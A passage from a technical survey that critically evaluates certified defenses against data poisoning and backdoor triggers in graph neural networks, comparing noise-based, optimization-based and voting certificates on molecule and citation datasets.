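One step in the calculation looks wrong. The attacker can add edges, delete them or do both, and these changes are not equally harmful. To save time, Kato and colleagues compute the certificate only for the mix that maximizes a constant in the likelihood ratio. For the MUTAG values, this rule selects deletions. But a two-class label needs 75.5% of the vote to be certified against ten deleted edges in the test graph, and 76.6% against ten added edges. For the NCI1 values, the rule selects additions, which require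 78.8%, although deletions require 81.6%. If the code follows the printed rule, some of the certified sizes are a little too large. The defender can fix this by checking every mix.

### Results against a single noise level

The baseline in the experiments is a version of BagFlip with $\beta_0 = \beta_1$. All four datasets consist of molecules in two classes. The table shows certified accuracy.

| Dataset | Poisoned graphs $p$ | Changed pairs per graph $\delta$ | One noise level | Two noise levels |
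|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 10 | 1 | 63.15% | 71.05% |
| MUTAG | 5 | 10 | 15.78% | 55.26% |
| DHFR | 10 | 1 | 18.42% | 40.13% |
| DHFR | 15 | 10 | 0% | 19.73% |
| NCI1 | 10 | 1 | 13% | 16% |
| NCI1 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 9% |
| AIDS | 15 | 40 | 0% | 73% |

Two noise levels do better in every row, but some of the differences are tiny. The gap between 63.15% and 71.05% on MUTAG is three of the 38 test graphs, and the gap of 3 percentage points on NCI1 is three of 100.

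The result on the AIDS dataset is by far the strongest. When the attacker changes one pair in each graph, certified accuracy is still about 80% with all 500 training graphs poisoned, while the baseline's falls to zero when 250 are poisoned.

The results on the other three datasets are much worse when compared with a classifier that always gives the same answer. The NCI1 test set has 50 graphs of each class, so this classifier's certified accuracy would be 50% for every $p$ and $\delta$, far above the defense's 16%. Both DHFR figures are also below 50%. About two thirds of the MUTAG molecules belong to the larger class, so always guessing that class should get around 25 of the 38 test graphs right. The defense certifies 27 in the easier setting and 21 in the harder one.

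### How much of the graph the noise leaves

The values of $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ help explain these results. In a noisy copy, a pair of nodes without an edge gains one with probability $1-\beta_0$, and a pair with an edge keeps it with probability $\beta_1$. The difference, $\beta_0 + \beta_1 - 1$, measures how much the noisy copy reveals about whether the pair originally had an edge.

| | $\beta_0$ | $\beta_1$ | Copy shows an edge where there is one | Copy shows an edge where there is none |
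|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, all four datasets | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | 40% |
| MUTAG | 0.8 | 0.3 | 30% | 20% |
| DHFR | 0.3 | 0.8 | 80% | 70% |
| NCI1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 90% | 80% |
| AIDS | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% | 40% |

With two noise levels, the sum $\beta_0+\beta_1$ is 1.1 on every dataset. If the sum were exactly 1, real and missing bonds would look the same, and the copy would be a random graph with no information about the molecule's structure. Kato and colleagues point out that the attacker's changes would then have no effect on the model. The certificate would cover any number of changed edges, because the network would no longer be using them.

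The search for good values almost had to end up near this limit. For each dataset, the researchers chose the values with the largest average certified number of poisoned graphs. This measure rewards heavy noise, since a rough normal approximation for two classes gives the number of changed pairs that a vote can withstand as

$$k \approx \left(\frac{s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)}{\beta_0 + \beta_1 - 1}\right)^2$$

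Here $k$ is the total number of changed pairs in the sample and the test graph. The standard deviation of one noisy pair, $s$, is between 0.3 and 0.5 for the chosen values. Reducing the sum from 1.2 to 1.1 roughly quadruples $k$ for the same vote.

The search moved in steps of 0.1 and required a sum above 1, so the lowest sum it could pick was 1.1. The baseline's search started at 0.6, so its lowest sum was 1.2, which it picked on every dataset. The comparison therefore mixes two differences, the number of noise levels and the amount of noise.

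On AIDS, the second difference probably explains most of the gap. With $\beta_0 = \beta_1 = 0.6$, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models covers only about 35 changed pairs in the test graph, even without any poisoned training data, so the baseline had to score zero at $\delta = 40$, however good its networks were. With a single noise level of 0.55, $\beta_0 + \beta_1$ would be 1.1 and the limit about 140 pairs, about the same as with the two levels Kato and colleagues chose. They remark that changing one probability by 0.1 made a surprisingly large difference on this dataset, as the approximation predicts.

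The search also gave the new method more chances to score well, since it covered 36 combinations for that method and only four for the baseline, and the researchers compared them by their results on the test graphs. MUTAG has only 38 test graphs, so picking the best combination this way might by itself add a few graphs to the new method's result.

### Classifying molecules without their bonds

If so little structure remains, much of the networks' accuracy must come from other information. The noise leaves the node features unchanged, so each network still receives the type of every atom and the number of atoms.

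For AIDS, the certificate shows that the bonds hardly affect the prediction. An average molecule in this dataset has about 16 bonds, and replacing them all with 16 different ones changes at most 32 pairs of atoms, which is within the budget of 40. Certifying such a molecule at $\delta = 40$ therefore proves that its label would stay the same if its atoms had the bonds of a completely different molecule, even though the prediction is supposed to depend on molecular structure.

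Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence in *No Metric to Rule Them All*. They trained three types of GNN on 13 graph datasets and altered versions of each, then compared the best model for each version over 100 runs. In one version, they replaced the edges with random ones, joining each pair of nodes with the same probability. Kato and colleagues' noise produces this kind of graph when $\beta_0+\beta_1=1$. The table compares accuracy on three altered versions with accuracy on the original graphs.

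| | AIDS | MUTAG | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | Higher | No significant difference | Lower |
| An edge between every pair of nodes | Higher | No significant difference | Lower |
| No edges at all | Lower | Lower | Lower |

GNNs classified the AIDS molecules more accurately with random bonds than with the real ones. On MUTAG, random bonds made no significant difference to accuracy, although the real bonds helped on a second measure of how well the models separated the classes. The real bonds improved both measures only on NCI1. Certified accuracy falls in the same order, from high on AIDS to middling on MUTAG and very low on NCI1. The study didn't include DHFR.

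Another altered version of the AIDS dataset suggests that the number of atoms may be enough to classify its molecules. Coupette and colleagues replaced the atom types with arbitrary node numbers and kept the bonds, and accuracy was higher than on any other version. A network can infer a molecule's size from such numbers, but the bonds may also have helped.

Earlier studies had found this weakness in graph datasets. *No Metric to Rule Them All* cites a 2020 study which found that some graph tasks can be solved without the graph structure. *On Graph Classification Networks, Datasets and Baselines* (2019) reports that simple networks, including one without message passing, beat most earlier graph classifiers.

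The obvious baseline is therefore an edge-blind network like the one Gosch and colleagues tried on Cora-ML, which here would read only the atom types. Kato and colleagues don't test one, but under their assumptions its certified accuracy would be the same for every $p$ and $\delta$, and it would need one training run instead of 1,000. Ordinary GNNs reach about 99% on AIDS in Li's experiments. If real bonds add as little as the random-edge test suggests, an edge-blind classifier should come close to that, whereas the noise-based certificate gives 73%.

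Noise-based certificates may still be useful on tasks where structure matters and the attacker's budget is small. On such tasks, the defender would choose lighter noise and accept a smaller certified size. Of these four datasets, NCI1 comes closest to testing this. The researchers could have chosen its noise level by certified accuracy at a fixed budget, an option they mention for future work. Instead, the NCI1 result comes from noisy copies in which an edge joins most pairs of atoms, whether or not they are bonded in the molecule.

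### Labels, features and new nodes

Kato and colleagues assume that graph labels stay constant, so their certificate covers clean-label poisoning but not the basic subgraph attack, which relabels every poisoned graph.

The likelihood-ratio argument fails when the attacker relabels training graphs, because the noise never changes labels. A sample that contains a relabeled graph could not have come from the clean dataset, whatever noise was added to its edges. The proof would have to count every such sample as a vote for the attacker and rely on the samples without relabeled graphs. On MUTAG, two thirds of the samples leave out a given graph, but only 44% leave out two given graphs, so the defense could cover at most one relabeled graph. On AIDS or NCI1, with 500 training graphs, it could cover up to six. Both limits assume a nearly unanimous vote and no trigger in the test graph.

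BagFlip can handle false training labels by also flipping labels at random, so that a false label might have come from the noise. Each label then counts as one more entry that the attacker can change. A graph version could do the same, but each network would have to learn from 50 noisy graphs, some with wrong labels. Gosch and colleagues cover changed labels by dividing the labels among classifiers, but only for node classification.

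The certificate also does not cover added nodes or changes to node features. This matters more here than for a defense that leaves most of the structure intact, because heavy noise on the edges makes the networks depend on the atom types, which GTA and the feature-based attack of Dong and colleagues can alter. An attacker who changes the features of a single atom in the test graph is outside both budgets, even if the certificate covers 40 changed bonds.

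## QPCert: an optimization-based certificate for node features

Gosch and colleagues introduced QPCert for node classification in 2024, two years before their method for dividing graphs into parts. It covers only changes to node features, which Kato and colleagues' certificate does not cover. QPCert is also a joint certificate, because it covers changes in the training data and at the test node together.

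QPCert describes with equations how a GNN's training responds to changed data, and a solver uses them to search for the most damaging change. The earlier certificates instead treat the GNN as a black box and count how many of its answers an attacker could change. With QPCert, the defender trains a single model on the full graph and takes no vote, so accuracy doesn't suffer from noise or missing edges.

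### The attacker's budget

The certificate applies to one graph in which a few nodes have labels. The defender knows that the features of some nodes, called verified nodes, are clean. The attacker can move the feature vector of each unverified node by at most $\delta$, and in the backdoor setting can do the same to the test node. The attacker can't change labels or edges, or add or delete nodes.

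A backdoor within this budget is clean-label. The attacker could add a faint pattern as the trigger to the features of some labeled papers in the target class, and later to the paper he wants misclassified.

$\delta$ can limit the change in each feature, the Euclidean length of the whole change, or the sum of the absolute changes, depending on how the defender measures distance. These limits differ greatly when a node has many features. If a node has 384 features and each may change by 0.1, its feature vector can move a Euclidean distance of almost 2, about twenty times as far as a Euclidean limit of 0.1 would allow.

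The voting certificates instead limit the number of edges, nodes or graphs the attacker changes, and usually allow any change to each one. They give no guarantee if the attacker controls every labeled node. QPCert sometimes does in that case if $\delta$ is small, but it no longer applies if the attacker changes even one node's features by more than $\delta$.

A certificate computed from the poisoned graph also covers the clean graph, as long as the poisoning stayed within the budget. The same is true for a test graph that already contains a trigger.

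### Training as a support vector machine

Suppose there are two classes, $+1$ and $-1$, and the sign of the network's output $f(i)$ is the predicted class of node $i$. Training minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|W\|^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i f(i)\big)$$

where $W$ holds the weights of the last layer and $y_i$ is the label of node $i$. The second term is the hinge loss. It is zero for a node whose output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The constant $C$ sets how much fitting the labels matters compared with keeping the weights small.

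The next ingredient is the neural tangent kernel,

$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta f(i),\ \nabla_\theta f(j)\big\rangle$$

where $\nabla_\theta f(i)$ lists how the output for node $i$ responds to a small change in each weight, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random starting weights. If $Q_{ij}$ is large, a training step that raises the output for node $j$ also raises the output for node $i$. The kernel therefore measures how similar the network considers two nodes.

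In a network of ordinary width, this similarity changes during training. In a very wide network, each weight barely moves, so the kernel stays almost constant. Training with the hinge loss then gives the same result as a support vector machine, a classifier that needs only the kernel and the labels. Chen and colleagues proved this for non-graph networks in 2021, and Gosch and colleagues extended the proof to GNNs.

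A support vector machine computes its output for a test node $t$ as

$$f(t) = \sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}$$

Each labeled node moves the output toward its own label, and nodes that resemble the test node have a stronger effect. Training sets each labeled node's weight $\alpha_i$ to a value between 0 and $C$.

The graph's edges enter through the kernel. The simplest case is SGC, a graph convolutional network without nonlinear steps. With one hidden layer, its kernel is twice the dot product of two nodes' features after two rounds of averaging over neighbors. The other GNNs have more complicated kernels, but these also depend on the features only through dot products.

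### From a two-level problem to a linear program

Let $s$ be the sign of the prediction on the unmodified graph. The attacker wants to make

$$s\sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,\tilde{Q}_{ti}$$

negative, where $\tilde{Q}$ is the kernel after his changes. If the smallest value he can reach is positive, he can't change the prediction. The difficulty is that the weights $\alpha_i$ also depend on his choice, because the model trains on the changed features. This makes it a two-level optimization problem, with the defender's training problem inside the attacker's.

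Gosch and colleagues turn it into a form that standard solvers accept:

1. **Replace training by its optimality conditions.** Let $m_i = y_i f(i)$ be the margin of labeled node $i$. The weights are optimal if each labeled node has $\alpha_i = 0$ and $m_i \ge 1$, or $\alpha_i = C$ and $m_i \le 1$, or a weight in between and $m_i = 1$. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Because the training problem is convex, they describe its solutions exactly, and this step loses nothing.
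2. **Express the alternatives with binary variables.** Two variables per labeled node, each 0 or 1, select which of the conditions applies. They switch constraints on and off with the help of large constants. A constant that is too small could hide a real attack and make the certificate invalid, so Gosch and colleagues derive safe values from the limits on the kernel.
3. **Bound the kernel.** The conditions still contain products $\alpha_j\tilde{Q}_{ij}$ of two unknowns. The defender computes the lowest and highest values, $Q^L_{ij}$ and $Q^U_{ij}$, that the attacker could give each kernel entry. A new variable $Z_{ij}$ then replaces the product, with $\alpha_j Q^L_{ij} \le Z_{ij} \le \alpha_j Q^U_{ij}$.

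The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which every constraint is linear and some variables must be whole numbers. With $m$ labeled nodes, it has $(m+1)^2 + 5m$ variables, of which $2m$ are binary. For 20 labeled nodes, it has 541 variables, 40 of them binary.

If the minimum is positive, the test node is certified. If it is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive, because the third step allows combinations of kernel entries that no actual change to the features could produce.

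To bound the kernel, the defender first bounds the dot products between nodes' feature vectors. Suppose the attacker can change each feature by at most $\delta$. If the attacker controls node $i$ but not node $j$, their dot product changes by at most $\delta\|x_j\|_1$, where $\|x_j\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of node $j$'s features. If the attacker controls both, the limit is $\delta\|x_i\|_1 + \delta\|x_j\|_1 + \delta^2 d$, where $d$ is the number of features. The defender then carries these limits through the formula for the kernel.

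### A toy case with two labeled nodes

Suppose a labeled node A has class $+1$ and features $(1, 0)$, a labeled node B has class $-1$ and features $(0, 1)$, and a test node has features $(0.8, 0.4)$. For simplicity, the kernel is the plain dot product, as if the graph had no edges, and $C = 2$.

Without an attack, A and B have a dot product of 0, so neither affects the other's margin. Both weights are 1, which gives each node a margin of 1. The output for the test node is $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$, so its predicted class is $+1$.

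Now the attacker may move each feature of A by up to 0.1. The bounds are

- 0.8 to 1.22 for A with itself,
- $-0.1$ to 0.1 for A with B,
- 0.68 to 0.92 for A with the test node.

The solver searches for the worst combination by making A's product with itself as large as possible, which lets A reach its margin with a smaller weight, and by making A as dissimilar to the test node as possible. The weights become about 0.73 for A and 1.07 for B, and the output is $0.68 \times 0.73 - 0.4 \times 1.07 \approx 0.07$. This is still positive, so the prediction is certified.

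A real attacker can't do this much damage. The strongest attack shifts A to $(1.1, -0.1)$, which lowers the output only to 0.25. The solver's solution requires A's first feature to rise in one kernel entry and fall in another. It also uses $-0.1$ for the product of A and B in one margin and $+0.1$ in the other.

The table shows how much this costs in the toy case.

| Nodes the attacker may move | Largest certified $\delta$ | Smallest $\delta$ at which an attack works |
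|---|---|---|
| A | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| A and the test node (backdoor) | 0.073 | 0.125 |

For $\delta = 0.1$ in the backdoor setting, the prediction is safe but QPCert can't prove it.

### Results in the backdoor settings

In their experiments, Gosch and colleagues computed the kernels of infinitely wide networks and trained support vector machines with them, rather than training actual neural networks. They compared an edge-blind network, which reads only a node's own features, with seven GNNs: a graph convolutional network (GCN), two GCN variants with skip connections, SGC, APPNP, GIN and GraphSAGE.

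Most tests used two classes. Cora-MLb contains the 1,235 papers in the two largest classes of Cora-ML. Each paper's features are 384 numbers that a language model computed from its abstract. WikiCSb, made in the same way from a graph of Wikipedia articles, has 4,660 nodes. Each dataset had only 20 labeled nodes. Gosch and colleagues also generated random graphs with 200 nodes, 80 of them labeled, in which nodes of the same class are more likely to share an edge.

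In one backdoor setting, the attacker controls the test node and some of the labeled nodes. On Cora-MLb and WikiCSb, controlling 10% of the labeled nodes means controlling two. In the other setting, all labeled nodes are clean, and the attacker controls the test node and some unlabeled nodes. The unlabeled nodes can still affect training because a GNN mixes their features into those of their labeled neighbors. In both settings, the test node joins the graph only after training.

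Most GNNs had clearly higher certified accuracy than the edge-blind network when the attacker controlled 10% of the unlabeled nodes on Cora-MLb or 20% on the random graphs. This was true even though the edge-blind network trains only on labeled nodes, so the attacker couldn't affect its training. The results were similar when the attacker controlled labeled nodes.

Averaging probably explains much of this advantage. A paper in Cora-MLb has about four neighbors, so its own features make up about a fifth of the average in a GCN. If its neighbors are clean, a shift of $\delta$ in its own features shrinks to about $\delta/5$, while the edge-blind network receives the full shift.

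GNNs also did better when the attacker could perturb the features of all 20 labeled nodes but not those of the test node. Certified accuracy stayed above zero for small $\delta$, whereas it would have to be zero under a certificate that allowed arbitrary changes to the labeled nodes.

### Connectivity and architecture

Edges also spread the attacker's changes to neighboring nodes. On WikiCSb, certified accuracy could fall sharply even when the attacker controlled only 2% of the unlabeled nodes. A node there has about 31 neighbors, so nearly half of all nodes have at least one neighbor the attacker controls.

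Gosch and colleagues varied the number of edges in the random graphs while the attacker controlled unlabeled nodes. Denser graphs had higher certified accuracy for small shifts, but much lower certified accuracy when $\delta$ was above 5% of the distance between the class averages. This crossover appeared for several GNNs and attack settings.

APPNP has a setting that controls how much a node relies on its own features versus the rest of the graph. On Cora-MLb, relying more on the graph helped for $\delta$ below 0.1 and hurt above that, but only when the attacker poisoned unlabeled nodes without a trigger at the test node.

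GIN and GraphSAGE had the lowest certified accuracy of the GNNs. Gosch and colleagues point out that both add features where the other designs average them. SGC did especially well, but part of its lead may come from the proof. Each kernel bound is the best possible for networks without nonlinear steps, such as SGC, but looser for the others. A lower certified accuracy can therefore result from looser bounds rather than a less robust network.

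To test how loose the certificate is, Gosch and colleagues attacked the models with a method that computes gradients through the whole training process. For small $\delta$, the attack did almost as much damage as the certificate allowed, but the gap widened as $\delta$ grew. The toy case suggests that this happens because the solver can combine increasingly extreme kernel entries that no single change of features would produce together.

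### Running time and other limits

Certifying one node of Cora-MLb or of a random graph took from several seconds to a minute on one processor. On the full Cora-ML graph, with seven classes and 20 labeled nodes per class, it took from one minute to ten hours on two processors. Gosch and colleagues tested only 100 nodes of that graph.

With more than two classes, the defender trains one support vector machine per class. The solver finds the lowest possible output for the predicted class and the highest for each of the others, and certifies the node only if the predicted class's lowest output is above the highest outputs of all the others. The attacker may need a different change to reach each of these extremes, so comparing them is another source of pessimism. The certified values of $\delta$ on Cora-ML were smaller than with two classes. When the attacker controlled 5% of the unlabeled nodes,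 only SGC did better than the edge-blind network.

The running time depends mainly on the number of labeled nodes. Gosch and colleagues consider the method a natural fit for node classification, where labels are often scarce. That is reasonable for a citation graph with 20 labels, but the running time rules out applications with thousands of labeled accounts or transactions.

The QPCert paper justifies the restriction to features with tasks such as spam and fake-news detection, where attackers can rewrite their own text. It leaves changes to the graph's structure as an open problem. QPCert therefore gives no protection against Dai and colleagues' attack, which adds trigger nodes and changes labels. It could apply to triggers hidden in features, like SPEAR's, if the attacker leaves the labels unchanged and keeps the feature changes within $\delta$.

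Gosch and colleagues also defend the small shifts, arguing that most work on certified poisoning defenses assumes unrealistically large changes to the data. They defend the use of verified nodes by pointing out that people often check a small part of a dataset by hand. They concede that the certificate is too pessimistic when most nodes are unverified but the attacker controls only a few of them.

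The assumption of infinite width is harder to assess. If a network's narrowest layer has $h$ units, its output differs from that of the support vector machine by at most a constant times $\ln h/\sqrt{h}$, with probability approaching 1 as $h$ grows. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, acknowledge that the constant is unknown, so a defender can't compute the bound. If the constant were 1, a certificate with a remaining output of 0.07, as in the toy case, would need a narrowest layer of about 20,000 units.

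A defender can avoid the problem by using the support vector machine itself, for which the guarantee holds with certainty. Training it on 20 labeled nodes takes little compute, and it is the model tested in the experiments.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, 2025) uses a different method that works for networks of ordinary width. It bounds all the weights that training on poisoned data could produce, then derives a limit on the backdoor's success rate from those bounds. However, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) report in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that these bounds can become useless after a few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

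### The certificate against changed labels

Sabanayagam and colleagues adapted the approach to an attacker who flips training labels but leaves the features unchanged. The kernel is then known, and the unknowns are the labels and the weights. Because each label is either $+1$ or $-1$ and the weights are bounded, their products have an exact linear form, so this certificate involves no relaxation. If the solver finds a minimum below zero, an attack therefore exists.

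The results show that training on few labels is fragile. On Cora-MLb with 20 labeled nodes, certified accuracy against a single flipped label was 79% for APPNP, 53% for GraphSAGE and 23% for the edge-blind network. With four flips, no prediction by any network was safe. On Citeseer, a citation graph with six classes and 120 labeled nodes, one flip reduced a GCN's certified accuracy from 66% to 11%, and two reduced it to zero.

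In these figures, the attacker can choose different flips for each test node. A real attacker poisons the data only once, so Sabanayagam and colleagues also computed how many of 50 test predictions he could change with a single set of flips. On Cora-MLb, about 44% of a GCN's predictions survived four flips, and the same share survived five. They do not establish why the share levels off. It may be that a few flips are enough to push nearly every prediction to one class, which leaves the nodes already in that class unchanged. These computations took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days.

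A defender can't cover a dirty-label backdoor by combining QPCert with the label certificate. The attacker changes both features and labels at once, but QPCert assumes clean labels and the label certificate assumes clean features.

The label certificate is practical only for a few hundred labeled nodes, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues found a way around this for small $C$. If

$$\max_i \sum_j |Q_{ij}| \le \frac{1}{C}$$

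no labeled node can exceed a margin of 1, so every weight equals $C$ whatever the labels are. The attacker can then no longer influence the weights, and with two classes the defender finds the best attack by flipping the most influential labels one after another. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, some predictions remained certified for up to 1,000 flips. A small $C$ can reduce clean accuracy, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe it as still competitive.

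They apply this only to labels, but it should also help with features, as long as the condition holds for every kernel the attacker could produce. In the toy case, $C = 0.4$ is small enough. If the attacker may move only node A, the largest certified $\delta$ then rises from 0.127 to 0.333, exactly where a real attack begins to work.

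## How large a trigger the certificates cover and what they cost

The certificates for changes to a graph's structure use budgets in different units. Some count pairs of nodes, some count whole nodes, and some count edges and node features together. Converting every budget into the number of nodes a trigger may use makes the certificates easier to compare with each other and with real attacks.

### One scale for the budgets

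A trigger on $t$ existing nodes can change up to $t(t-1)/2$ pairs, or $t(t+1)/2$ items if it also changes the features of those nodes.

| Trigger nodes | Pairs the trigger can change | Pairs plus node features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 6 | 15 | 21 |
| 9 | 36 | 45 |
| 13 | 78 | 91 |
| 15 | 105 | 120 |

A certificate for six changed pairs therefore covers four nodes. The budget in Yang and colleagues' hash-voting defense also includes features, so a budget of 13 covers four nodes and a budget of 20 covers five. In Kato and colleagues' noise-based certificate, $\delta = 10$ covers five nodes and $\delta = 40$ covers nine, provided the attacker does not change the features. GraphProt's budget is already a number of nodes.

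This scale counts only the edges among the trigger nodes, which are the ones the basic subgraph attack rewires. An attacker who owns an account on a social network can also connect it to accounts outside the trigger. In a 15-node graph, changing all 14 possible edges of one node and its features takes 15 changes, so a hash-voting budget of 13 does not fully cover even one node. GraphProt handles this case better because it samples whole nodes.

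QPCert does not fit on a scale of fully controlled nodes, because its $\delta$ limits how far each node's features may move, while an attacker who fully controls a node can replace its features with anything. If every feature had to lie between 0 and 1, a limit of $\delta = 1 per feature would give an attacker full control of them, but QPCert's useful results are for much smaller shifts. Its budget is therefore zero fully controlled nodes, although it protects against small changes to many nodes that the other certificates would not cover.

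### The triggers that attackers use

Zhang and colleagues use larger random subgraph triggers on datasets with larger graphs, from 3 nodes on Bitcoin to 13 on Twitter and 15 on COLLAB.

Attackers who train a network to design the trigger need far fewer nodes. In the federated attack of Yang and colleagues, the network scores each node by its connections and features, then places the trigger on the highest-scoring nodes. In one version it also chooses the number of nodes, up to five. Across six datasets, these triggers averaged 3.2 to 4.7 nodes and 1.6 to 4.5 edges in the training graphs. They succeeded 86% to 99% of the time, compared with 40% to 63% for random four-node triggers spread over the same malicious clients. Both success ranges are probably too high, because the test seems to include graphs that already belonged to the target class.

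Both the position and the shape of the trigger affect how often the attack succeeds. On Bitcoin, the four-node trigger succeeded 99% of the time. The rate fell to 81% with random positions, 77% with random shapes and 63% with both.

Larger graphs did not lead to larger learned triggers. The smallest triggers were on DD, whose protein graphs are many times larger than Bitcoin's transaction graphs. Even when the trigger had exactly three nodes, the attack succeeded between 76% and 99% of the time.

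The small edge counts in the training graphs understate what a certificate has to cover, because Yang and colleagues connected every pair of the chosen nodes at test time. With four nodes, this can take up to six new edges and four feature changes, which is within a budget of 13. Five nodes can take 15 changes, which exceeds the budget. But if the five nodes were already linked in a chain, four of the ten edges exist, and the trigger needs only 11 changes. A budget of 13 therefore also covers many five-node triggers.

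Other learned attacks use triggers of about the same size. GTA's triggers had three nodes in its own test on toxic molecules and five in GraphProt's experiments, and Dai and colleagues attach at most three new nodes to each target.

### Coverage and accuracy side by side

The table lists one or two results for each method. Normal accuracy is the accuracy of an ordinary GNN with no attack and no defense. Trigger nodes are existing nodes unless marked otherwise.

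| Method and dataset | Kind of certificate | Nodes covered | Certified accuracy | Normal accuracy | Queries or trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node-pair subsampling, Twitter | Fixed-model | 3, edges only | Not reported | 71% | 100 queries |
| GraphProt-R, AIDS | Fixed-model | Up to 3, or 4 new nodes, in an average molecule | 36%, trigger size not stated | 92% | 1,000 queries |
| Hash voting with 30 parts, Bitcoin | Fixed-model | 4, with features | 44% | 73% | 30 queries |
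| Hash voting with 50 parts, Bitcoin | Fixed-model | 4, with features | 58% | 73% | 50 queries |
| PGNNCert, edge-centric, DD | Training-set | 3 in a single training graph, edges only | 58% | 80% | 60 models |
| Edge noise, MUTAG | Joint | 5 in the test graph and in each of 5 training graphs, edges only | 55% | Not reported | 1,000 models |
| Edge noise, AIDS | Joint | 9 in the test graph and in each of 15 training graphs, edges only | 73% | Not reported | 1,000 models |

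The rows can't be ranked against each other because their datasets and kinds of guarantee differ. Most of the certified accuracies are at best slightly higher than that of a classifier that always gives the same answer. Edge noise on the AIDS dataset is the exception, but the networks there hardly use the chemical bonds, which are the graphs' edges.

Hash voting provides the clearest example of a certificate that covers a real attack. The four-node version of Yang and colleagues' attack needs at most ten changes. With 30 parts, at least 44% of the Bitcoin test graphs keep their correct label under any such trigger, and with 50 parts at least 58% do. The guarantee is for a fixed model, so the attackers' false training labels do not affect it.

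The three-node version of GTA would also fit within this budget, since it needs at most six changes. The five-node version can need 15 changes, which thirty parts can cover only if they all give the same label and that label also wins ties.

It is unclear what share of graphs the other fixed-model certificates protect. Zhang and colleagues give the distribution of certified sizes only for Twitter, where the default trigger is far too large for the certificate to cover, and *GraphProt* reports certified accuracy without a trigger size.

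The joint certificate covers none of these dirty-label attacks, because it holds only if training labels stay correct. Its poisoning budgets are also small, at five graphs on MUTAG and 15 on AIDS, or about 3% of the training data. Zhang and colleagues poison 5% by default, and the federated attack poisons about 10%.

The certified sizes also vary widely between datasets. With clean training data, Kato and colleagues certify an average of 80 changed pairs on AIDS, 36 on MUTAG, 6 on DHFR and 1.4 on NCI1, counting misclassified graphs as zero. The AIDS average would be enough to cover a 13-node trigger, but the NCI1 average is too small for a three-node one.

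The certificates fall even further short of covering attacks on node classification. Dai and colleagues poisoned 160 nodes of a citation graph with up to three new nodes each, for a total of up to 480. In Li's node-centric division, each new node can alter one classifier, so covering all 480 would take at least 960 classifiers. Even then, the certificate would not cover the attack's false labels.

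### Certified accuracy and attack success

Certified accuracy covers every trigger within the budget, while an attack success rate measures one particular attack, so a defense can do well on one and badly on the other. GraphProt-R and node-pair subsampling both resisted triggers larger than their proofs cover, but a trigger designed to defeat either one might work better.

Certified accuracy is hard to convert into a limit on the attack's success rate, because it counts every class and the attacker cares about only some of them. Suppose a Bitcoin test set has 50 illicit and 50 licit transaction graphs, and the attacker wants illicit ones labeled "licit". A certified accuracy of 44% means that 44 graphs are safe. If all 44 are illicit, the attack can succeed on at most 6 of the 50 illicit graphs, or 12%. But if all 44 are licit, the certificate doesn't limit the attack's success rate.

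Papers could fix this by reporting certified accuracy for each class. This would matter most for hash voting on small graphs, where empty parts can decide the vote.

### Why covering larger triggers costs accuracy

All the voting methods rely on most votes being unaffected by the trigger. The defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so the only way to keep it out of most votes is to leave most of the graph out of each vote.

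Suppose each copy of a graph keeps a share $\kappa$ of its node pairs, and the trigger changes $k$ of them. In a large graph, a copy misses the whole trigger with probability of about $(1-\kappa)^k$. Even if the vote is unanimous, this has to be above one half, so

$$\kappa < 1 - 2^{-1/k} \approx \frac{0.69}{k}$$

A five-node trigger can change ten node pairs, which limits each copy to about 7% of the graph's pairs. Hash voting is slightly stricter because it needs about $2k$ parts to survive $k$ changes, so each part holds about $0.5/k$ of the graph.

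When the defender samples whole nodes, $k$ is the number of trigger nodes. For five trigger nodes, a sample can contain about 13% of the nodes, but fewer than 2% of the edges, because an edge survives only if both of its ends are in the sample. Sampling nodes loses more of the structure but also protects the features.

Adding noise, like sampling, loses more information about the original graph as the certificate covers larger triggers. To cover four times as many changed pairs, Kato and colleagues' method must roughly halve $\beta_0+\beta_1-1$. When this value is small, halving it leaves each noisy pair with only about a quarter as much information about the original graph.

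The accuracy lost depends on how much a classifier can learn from the edges that are left. Seven percent of the edges is one edge in a Bitcoin graph with 14, but more than 150 in a graph with 2,337, the average in the densest dataset of the federated experiments. A five-node trigger should be much easier to defend against in the larger graph.

Yang and colleagues' results partly fit this. Certified accuracy was far below normal accuracy on small graphs such as those in MUTAG, but in some other cases it was close to normal even when the certificate covered 20 changes.

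### Rewiring the noisy graph

*AuditVotes* (2025) tries to recover some of the lost accuracy by repairing each noisy copy before the GNN labels it. It is mainly a method for node classification. It builds on SparseSmooth, an earlier certificate that adds and deletes edges with separate probabilities, as Kato and colleagues do, but only in the test graph. The procedure for one vote is:

1. Add an edge to each unconnected pair with probability $p_+$, and delete each existing edge with probability $p_-$.
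2. Estimate from the node features which pairs are likely to be connected. Delete the least plausible edges and add the most plausible missing ones, in numbers that match the expected amount of noise.
3. Let the GNN label the target node in the repaired graph.
4. Discard the vote if the GNN's confidence is below a threshold.

The best version of the second step, called SimAug, compares the features of two nodes under several learned weightings and averages the results. It learns the weightings by distinguishing real edges from missing ones in the training graph. This takes little extra time. On the citation graph Cora-ML, the whole run took about nine minutes, slightly less than SparseSmooth alone, because the repaired graphs have fewer edges.

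The table shows certified accuracy when the attacker may add 20 edges, with $p_+ = 0.2$ and $p_- = 0.6$. It leaves out the confidence filter.

| | SparseSmooth | With SimAug |
|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 14.7% | 70.9% |
| Cora-ML | 14.0% | 71.2% |
| PubMed | Ran out of memory | 80.0% |

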